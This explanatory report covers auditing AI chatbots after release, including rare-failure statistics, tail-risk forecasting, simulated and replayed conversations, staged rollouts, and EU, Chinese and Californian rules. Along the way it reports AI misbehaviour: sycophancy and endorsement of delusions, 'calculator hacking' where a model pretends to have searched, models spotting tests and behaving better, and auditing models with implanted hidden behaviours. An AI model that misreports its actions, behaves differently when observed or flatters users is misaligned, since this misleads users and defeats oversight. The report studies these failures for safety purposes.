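A widely used model needs auditing after release as well as before. Tests before release are usually too small to find rare failures and too short to find ones that develop slowly, and they can't measure what happens to the people who use the model. A company with millions of users can run experiments large enough to detect small changes in rare harms, something outside researchers mostly can't do.

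### What can a test before release rule out?

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in 10,000 conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have about 30,000 failures daily.

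To be 95% confident that a service with V conversations a day will have fewer than F failures a day, a developer needs about 3V/F test conversations without a failure. If the limit is 100 failures a day, a service with 100 million conversations a day needs 3 million failure-free tests, while one with 100,000 conversations a day needs only 3,000. The amount of testing should therefore grow with reach. If even one failure a year would be too many, the larger service would need about 110 billion failure-free tests. Nobody can run that many, so protection against the most severe failures has to come from other measures, such as isolating the model and limiting who can use it.

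Common faults are much easier to find. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, and a few hundred tests would reveal a fault that frequent if the tests resembled what people really ask.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a query that gets a safe reply 999 times may get a dangerous one on the thousandth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query gets a bad reply its elicitation probability, and use it to forecast failures that a small test would not show.

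They first estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for more dangerous queries. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums, gives reasons to expect such a line for many kinds of data. To forecast the worst of a much larger number of queries, n, the researchers extend the line to that n, read off ψ and convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

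For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries fails one time in 10⁸ and the worst of 1,000 fails one time in 10⁴. The exponent halves, and on the fitted line it halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would fail one time in 100, and the worst of 100,000 one time in 10. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures.

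Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure the developer.

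The forecasts assume that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption may fail when a new feature changes what people ask, or when attackers adapt to the model. The researchers also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million conversations a day means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000.

Estimating each elicitation probability by brute force is expensive, because a failure that happens one time in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of replies to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way. They alter the model's internal activity to make a deliberately worse version, collect replies from that version, and weight each bad reply by how likely the original model was to write it:

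estimated risk = average of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

In this formula, h(x) is 1 if reply x is bad and 0 if it isn't, P(x) is the original model's probability of writing it, and Q(x) is the worse version's. If the original is 2,000 times less likely than the worse version to write a particular bad reply, that reply counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than brute force. It also estimated sycophancy more efficiently, though only on 20 leading questions and two small models.

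Angell and colleagues also found that the rate of harmful answers depends heavily on wording. When they asked the small model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, it gave a harmful answer about one time in a million. With the worst of 25 innocent-looking rewordings, it did so almost one time in five. Millions of users ask similar questions in their own words, so some will accidentally use a wording that often produces harmful answers.

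The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. The experiments also covered only single replies.

### Tests that last more than one message

Sycophancy, support for delusions and poor responses to people in crisis often develop over a conversation, so a test of single replies can miss them. The table shows how often three Claude models responded appropriately in Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm.

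| Model | Single message with clear risk | Conversation of many turns | Real conversation, continued by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The models look almost equally safe on single messages but very different in longer conversations. In the last test, they took over conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly, so that test measures how well a model recovers from a bad start.

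Developers can test long conversations cheaply by having another AI model play the user. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) built 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages and presses for a particular answer. A judge model scores sycophancy separately from whether the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings. Without the second score, a developer could train a chatbot to be cold and count that as progress. The eight models tested tended either to give in under pressure or to become cold and paternalistic when told to put accuracy first. The failure rates don't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that made another model fail.

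Simulated users also differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and too positive in their feedback. Claude is more often sycophantic when users push back, so a simulator that rarely objects could make a chatbot look better than it is. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each of 530 people who had compared four models. The imitations ranked the models in roughly the same order as the people did, but they predicted individual judgments poorly and talked about different subjects. Simulated users therefore seem useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot, but not for estimating how many people either version will fail.

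Automated auditors work in a similar way but search more widely for bad behaviour. In Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, an auditor model follows a short instruction to set up a situation and talk to the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 instructions, with two auditors and three judges. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. The scores are useful for comparing models, but the absolute scores depend on how many of the instructions invite the behaviour. A companion tool, Bloom, starts from one behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs. Anthropic has used it to compare 16 models on delusional sycophancy.

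It is hard to know what an auditor misses, because nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's faults. *AuditBench* (2026) addresses this by using 56 models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours. An auditing agent's success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour in, and some tools that worked well alone didn't help the agent. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an auditor brings out can also depend on the background information it receives.

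Auditors can replay real conversations instead of simulating users. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, and had newer models write the next reply after each user message. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% of the original ones. About half of that difference is probably due to how the conversations were selected rather than to improvement in the models. The researchers had picked conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly, and when GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, answered the same messages again, its rate was only 50.3%. The rate for one version of Grok 4.20 was still about 70%.

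Longer conversation histories made some behaviour worse. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Moore and colleagues point out that the test may also understate the problem because it leaves out features such as memory across conversations.

Two tests of the same model can give opposite impressions. In tests with simulated users, Claude Opus 4.5 scored at least 70% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. But when it continued older real conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, it corrected course only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks Haiku did better because it was trained to push back more, sometimes more than users liked. Anthropic did not limit the test to conversations that needed correcting, so even a perfect model might score well below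 100%.

A test can also examine something other than the product people use. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran the same kinds of simulated conversation on ChatGPT's website and through its API, which programmers use to connect to the model. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API, while GPT-5 was somewhat worse on the website. When they retested the same API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed. The study had only 14 conversations for each combination, partly because research assistants had to copy the website's messages by hand. Anthropic has since added an option to Petri that runs tests with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software.

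### Do the tests predict what happens after release?

OpenAI has compared its forecasts of how often a model will misbehave with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and again in real conversations after the release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

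Among types of prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. They were less good at predicting exact rates, and for GPT-5.4 they did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Their worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live service, which engineers can probably reduce.

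Replays are also harder than conventional tests for the model to distinguish from real conversations. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it flagged about 99% or more of conventional tests but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replays was much closer to the rate for real conversations. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

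But the method grades one reply at a time, so it cannot show a user becoming attached over several months. It can also miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same approach with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. On average, the predictions were within a factor of about three of the real rates, but the errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they would be poorly suited to studying dependence or persuasion drift. The 19 categories the researchers tracked include emotional reliance,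 but none is called sycophancy.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. For the 11 models that Petri had also ranked, the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. That is encouraging for comparing models, but they warn that both methods may mainly measure general quality, not the risk of serious failures.

### Releasing in stages and comparing for longer

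A company can limit the damage from faults it failed to predict by releasing a new model to a small share of its users first. If 1% of users have it, a fault that would cause 30,000 failures a day causes 300. On a service with 100 million daily conversations, that 1% would have a million. A failure that occurs once in 330,000 conversations would then have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a day, though somebody would still have to recognise it.

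Detecting slow harms requires longer A/B tests. In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI describes A/B tests that measure thumbs-up clicks, preferences and patterns of use, but not how people are doing weeks later. A company could keep two groups of users on different versions of a model for eight weeks, then ask about loneliness and time with friends, and count how many people in each group show signs of heightened attachment. A shorter test would favour a warm chatbot because the chatbot's appeal fades over the weeks.

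Such comparisons need many people. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the prevalences in the two groups. Detecting a rise in heightened attachment from 0.15% to 0.18% of weekly users takes about 287,000 people per group. At ChatGPT's size, that rise would mean 360,000 more attached people a week, and the test would need only about one user in 2,000. Researchers who recruited 1,000 people per group would expect to find one or two attached people in each. If a classifier also wrongly flagged 0.1% of users in both groups, the company would need about 460,000 per group.

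An audit needs fewer participants if it studies the people most at risk. If 3% of heavy users were attached and an update raised that to 3.6%, about 14,000 people per group would be enough to detect the increase.

Small changes can also add up over many updates without any single test detecting them. Suppose each update raises the prevalence of attachment by a fiftieth, so the first raises it from 0.150% to 0.153%. Detecting that rise would take about 26 million people per group. After ten such updates the prevalence would be about 0.183%, and a company could detect the total rise with about 240,000 people per group, but only if it had kept some users on the original model. These users would miss improvements, so they should be free to switch to the new model. The company should move them at once if it finds a serious fault in the old one.

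### Following people without reading their conversations

A thousand worrying conversations in a month could come from a thousand people who had one each, or from 20 people who had 50 each. The second case would be a stronger sign of dependence, but the count of conversations is the same in both. Keeping one conversation per user, as Anthropic did in its study of personal guidance, prevents heavy users from dominating the figures but also hides whether someone comes back every night.

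To count people, a company has to link each user's conversations, which is more intrusive than examining them separately. It could reduce the intrusion by having a classifier score each conversation and add the score to the account's running total. Analysts would see only how many accounts passed a threshold, and the company would delete the totals after a few months. The totals would still be sensitive, since a leaked list of accounts with high scores for suicidal thoughts could do great harm.

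Anthropic suggests finding out what people did after receiving guidance from Claude by interviewing them. People who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't, but this matters less if the company compares two randomly assigned groups and similar people respond in both.

### What should trigger an audit?

Reach and capability can each grow without the other, so a company should have separate triggers for them. The table proposes some.

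| Change | Main worry | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Users increase tenfold, or the chatbot reaches a new group such as teenagers | Rare failures become daily events | Enlarge the tests in proportion, using the new group's questions |
| The chatbot gains or extends a memory | Sycophancy and attachment | Replay long histories with and without memory, then compare users for eight weeks |
| The company changes the reward signal | Flattery in chats and cheating by agents | Test for both, and keep a holdout group |
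| The chatbot's manner changes, or an old model disappears | Distress among attached users | Give notice and release in stages |
| The model can newly send messages or spend money for users | Mistakes that nobody checks | Test with simulated accounts, then start with low limits |
| Capability jumps from one version to the next | Severe harm before any release | Test isolation and misuse before running many copies, even inside the company |

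The evidence that memory makes sycophancy worse is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results with user profiles support the claim, but OpenAI has seen the effect only in some cases and has no evidence that it is broad. That uncertainty is a reason to test each new memory feature.

An auditor who looked only at user numbers would miss some risky products. A companion app with 50,000 users may need little testing for dangerous capabilities, but its users might talk to it for hours a day about their most personal problems. Its developer should study dependence much earlier than the developer of a homework helper with ten times as many users.

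Triggers also work only if the company recognises that a change matters. OpenAI expected its flattering update to be fairly subtle, and afterwards concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks can't run a full audit each time, but it could run automated tests on every update and save the longer studies for the changes listed in the table.

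### Who should pay, and who should see the data?

A large company can afford automated tests. Assuming it costs five cents to generate and grade a conversation, the 3 million clean tests in the earlier example would cost $150,000. A university group might struggle to afford that for every new model, so it makes sense for companies to pay in proportion to their reach.

The long conversations most useful for studying dependence are among the hardest to share. Moore and colleagues limited their main test to 20 messages at a time because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer histories, which they did not release.

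Users' privacy choices also limit the data. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out ChatGPT's Temporary Chats. People with the most sensitive problems may be more likely to opt out or use Temporary Chats, in which case the estimates would miss some of the users most at risk.

Outside researchers could check a company's figures without taking everybody's conversations if they wrote their own analysis, ran it on the company's computers and took away only totals, much as in Anthropic's pilot. They should also be able to read a random sample of conversations from users who have agreed to this, because otherwise they can't tell how often the classifiers are wrong. The public needs less detail, but should at least get the prevalence figures, the classifiers' error rates and a dated list of changes to each model,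 so that outsiders can tell whether an earlier test still applies to the current product.

Graders should be independent as well. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see the tool's results as neutral. Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to judge 15 models from four companies, and acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

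Companies could also publish their forecasts before each release. A company might predict that between 0.13% and 0.17% of weekly users will show heightened attachment, then report the actual figure three months later. If its forecasts were repeatedly too low, regulators and customers would have reason to doubt the next one. They would still have to trust the company's own count, unless an independent group ran the classifier.

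## Do laws and company safety rules count users or capability?

Most rules for advanced AI start from capability, which legislators usually estimate from the computing power used in training. The main rules based on the number of users are the European Union's Digital Services Act, which now places its strictest duties on at least part of ChatGPT, and China's rules on companion chatbots. Training compute doesn't reflect how many people use a model. Rules based on user numbers miss dangerous models that nobody outside the company has used, as well as small services whose users are unusually vulnerable.

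### Europe's AI Act starts with compute

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model poses this risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold.

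One advantage of compute is that a developer knows the figure before anybody uses the model. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. Otherwise it must assess and reduce the model's risks and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

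The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists seven criteria for this decision. Five describe the model itself, such as its size, training data and benchmark results. The sixth is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the European market, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. The seventh is the number of registered end-users, for which the law sets no threshold.

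A model that passes the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but passing 10,000 business users meets only one of seven criteria that the European Commission weighs together. The law's explanatory notes are also ambiguous about whether reach could be enough. *Recital 111* lists "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but the same sentence begins by saying that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. The Commission's preliminary guidance on AI agents mentions a model's autonomy and tool use as factors that could decide a designation.

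It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model because of its reach. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not to explain why each model is on it. The models behind the most popular chatbots probably pass the compute threshold anyway. The reach criteria would matter more for a small, cheap model that thousands of companies had built into their products.

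### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act regulates online services, whatever model they run on. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine, making it the first AI chatbot in this tier (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users, three and a half times the threshold. The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the companies' methods (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

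The declared figure covers only people who used ChatGPT's search function, so ChatGPT's total European audience must be larger. OpenAI had made the same distinction a year earlier, when it reported 120.4 million monthly users for the six months to September 2025, a figure it said was "not ChatGPT use as a whole" (Euronews, 2025). The Commission took another ten months to designate the service. Slaughter and May, a law firm, points to a continuing debate over whether a chatbot could count as a search engine.

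OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce the risk of spreading illegal content and risks to minors, elections, public security, fundamental rights, and users' physical and mental wellbeing. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* also lists independent audits and data access for approved researchers as requirements. OpenAI could face fines of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

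OpenAI must assess these risks every year and before it introduces functions likely to have a critical impact on them. Slaughter and May think this may be hard to apply to AI services, whose models and features change quickly. For example, OpenAI might have concluded in good faith that the flattering GPT-4o update was too minor to need a new assessment, and a yearly one would have come too late to help.

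Enforcement is also slow. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and, according to PPC Land, fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risks from illegal products.

The greatest uncertainty is how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of a local election. The law should apply when a user asks for the candidates' names, but it may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have caused a different problem. Platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users post, so the label could have implied that a chatbot's replies were somebody else's content.

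In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see two ways the law might still apply to ordinary conversation. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and the chat function may be one of those. Even if it isn't, the assessment should cover how the underlying model's design affects the information people receive. But they point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. The Commission describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" and claims the power to investigate any related system, so it could still interpret the law broadly.

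On a narrow reading, the two European laws could both leave out emotional dependence on chatbots. The Digital Services Act covers mental wellbeing but might not cover the conversations in which someone becomes attached to ChatGPT. The AI Act covers the model behind those conversations, but its duties on systemic risk exist mainly because of what the most capable models can do.

### China regulates the relationship

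China's rules are the most direct attempt to regulate dependence. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the final text. The rules apply to services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating.

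According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), a provider must assess a service's safety and send the authorities a report before launching it, whatever its size. The provider must do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The monthly threshold is 1/450 of the European one. A new assessment and report are also required when the provider adds human-like features, when new technology significantly changes the service, and when there may be a risk to national security or the public interest.

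Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists providers' duties. Providers must not design a service to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. If someone shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them that they are talking to an AI, and after every two hours of continuous use it must show how long they have been using the service. It must let people leave easily, without prolonging the conversation, and give notice before closing the service. Children may not have virtual partners or virtual family members.

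The rules also prohibit "excessively catering to users", which is close to a ban on sycophancy, but its scope depends on how the clause is read. Latham & Watkins' summary lists catering to users, inducing dependence *and* damaging their real relationships, while Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or". Flattery alone could break the rule under the "or" reading, whereas the "and" reading might require a regulator to show that it had also harmed somebody's relationships, which researchers have found very difficult.

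General-purpose chatbots may escape these rules. The final text excludes question-answering services and work assistants if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, but many people use the same chatbot for work and for emotional support. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) examine an earlier draft and describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing to classify conversations instead of products. A conversation would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the system recognises the user's emotions, this recognition affects its replies, and it writes in a structured empathetic style. This would track the relevant behaviour more closely, but a company would have to analyse people's feelings to find out whether the rules applied.

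The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and the higher range applies only when a violation endangers life and health and has harmful consequences. An order to stop providing the service would deter a large company much more. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) also criticises the rules for defining vulnerable groups by a single standard, and recommends taking users' mental condition into account. The special protections are for children and the elderly, so they would not cover a 35-year-old in a manic episode.

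### American rules on catastrophe and companionship

California regulates the two kinds of danger separately. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework and summarizing for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. That last duty could cover a research model with no public users, like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

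A revenue threshold loosely tracks reach, since companies with large audiences often earn a lot, but it mainly spares small developers the cost of compliance. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that made a hundred million people slightly lonelier would not meet that definition, however large the total harm.

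SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, has no minimum for users, compute or revenue. Operators must tell people that they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users known to be minors to take a break. Singer and Sheehan contrast China, which relies on officials to prescribe and check safeguards, with California, which lets people sue for damages. They suggest that lawsuits may suit continuing harm to individuals, and detailed technical rules may suit larger threats. But a lawsuit requires somebody who can show an injury, so it is a poor remedy when a billion people each lose 53 minutes of healthy life.

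The main proposals in Congress concern the most advanced models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, with access to models before their public release, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

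The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring this by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text and wouldn't change if the model's audience grew from a thousand people to a billion.

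Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which is training with a reward signal. Højmark and colleagues found that such training made versions of o3 more inclined to please whoever scored them. If Kaplan is right, the limit might therefore make widely used models more sycophantic, even though it is meant to make powerful models safer.

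### What the companies' own frameworks cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories on 15 April 2025 and said it would address it through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The remaining categories were biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

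The revised framework also says that OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A slow harm that the company could reverse with an update fails the last condition almost by definition, even if it affects hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI published these criteria nine days before it began releasing its flattering update.

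It is reasonable to argue for leaving persuasion out, since the eight-week experiment on basic income found little effect from covert persuasion, and a framework that covers everything may distract staff from the worst dangers. But the alternatives OpenAI named are mostly aimed at people who misuse its products. A campaign that asks ChatGPT for propaganda breaks a rule, though investigations of misuse might not detect a model that leans slightly to one side with everybody. The Model Spec discourages such a slant, as it discouraged sycophancy before the update, but enforcing that principle requires a test.

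OpenAI has since filled some of the gap with measures outside the framework. In October 2025 it promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests before releases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) introduced written safety arguments and a review each time a model moves from research to staff use and then to the public. The reviews give the company more chances to catch a dangerous model before it has any users. They could also guard against sycophancy if reviewers ask for stronger evidence when a model is expected to reach a billion people.

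Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction on persuasion in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. The European code of practice for general-purpose models, published two months earlier, also lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, which may have influenced the decision. Google's threshold still depends on what a model can do when someone misuses it, so a weakly persuasive chatbot with an accidental slant would probably fall below it no matter how many people used it.

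### What each trigger misses

| Rule | Trigger | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations, or a decision by the Commission | Small models with large audiences, unless the Commission acts |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Unreleased models, small services and perhaps ordinary conversation |
| China's rules on human-like services | Any launch, then 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | General chatbots that people use as companions |
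| California's SB 243 | Offering a companion chatbot of any size | Subtle bias and persuasion drift |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Gradual harm spread over many people |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability in three areas | Dependence, persuasion and other slow harms |

User thresholds can also take effect late. Suppose a new chatbot gains 15 million European users every month, and the law uses a six-month average. The average passes the 45 million threshold after six months, when it reaches 52.5 million, but by then the chatbot has 90 million users. If the Commission designates it that same day and allows four months for compliance, the duties begin when it has 150 million users, whereas a compute threshold would have applied before it had any.

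Counting each service separately creates another gap. If 1,000 companion apps have 40,000 monthly users each, they reach 40 million people, but none comes near the European threshold or even China's. Yet all of them could run on the same model and share its faults. Of these measures, only the AI Act's count of business users is designed to detect this, because it covers other companies' use of the model. But it counts only registered users, and a developer who downloads an open model may never register.

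Small services with vulnerable users are hard to find by counting users. A companion app whose 50,000 users talked to it for two hours a day would have 100,000 hours of conversation a day, while a homework helper whose 500,000 users spent five minutes a day on it would have about 42,000. Regulators could set a threshold in hours instead, and China already requires safety assessments to include how long people use a service and how old they are. A threshold in hours would still miss an app that a few thousand suicidal people used for ten minutes a night, which is a good reason to require some basic protections of companion services of every size, as SB 243 does.
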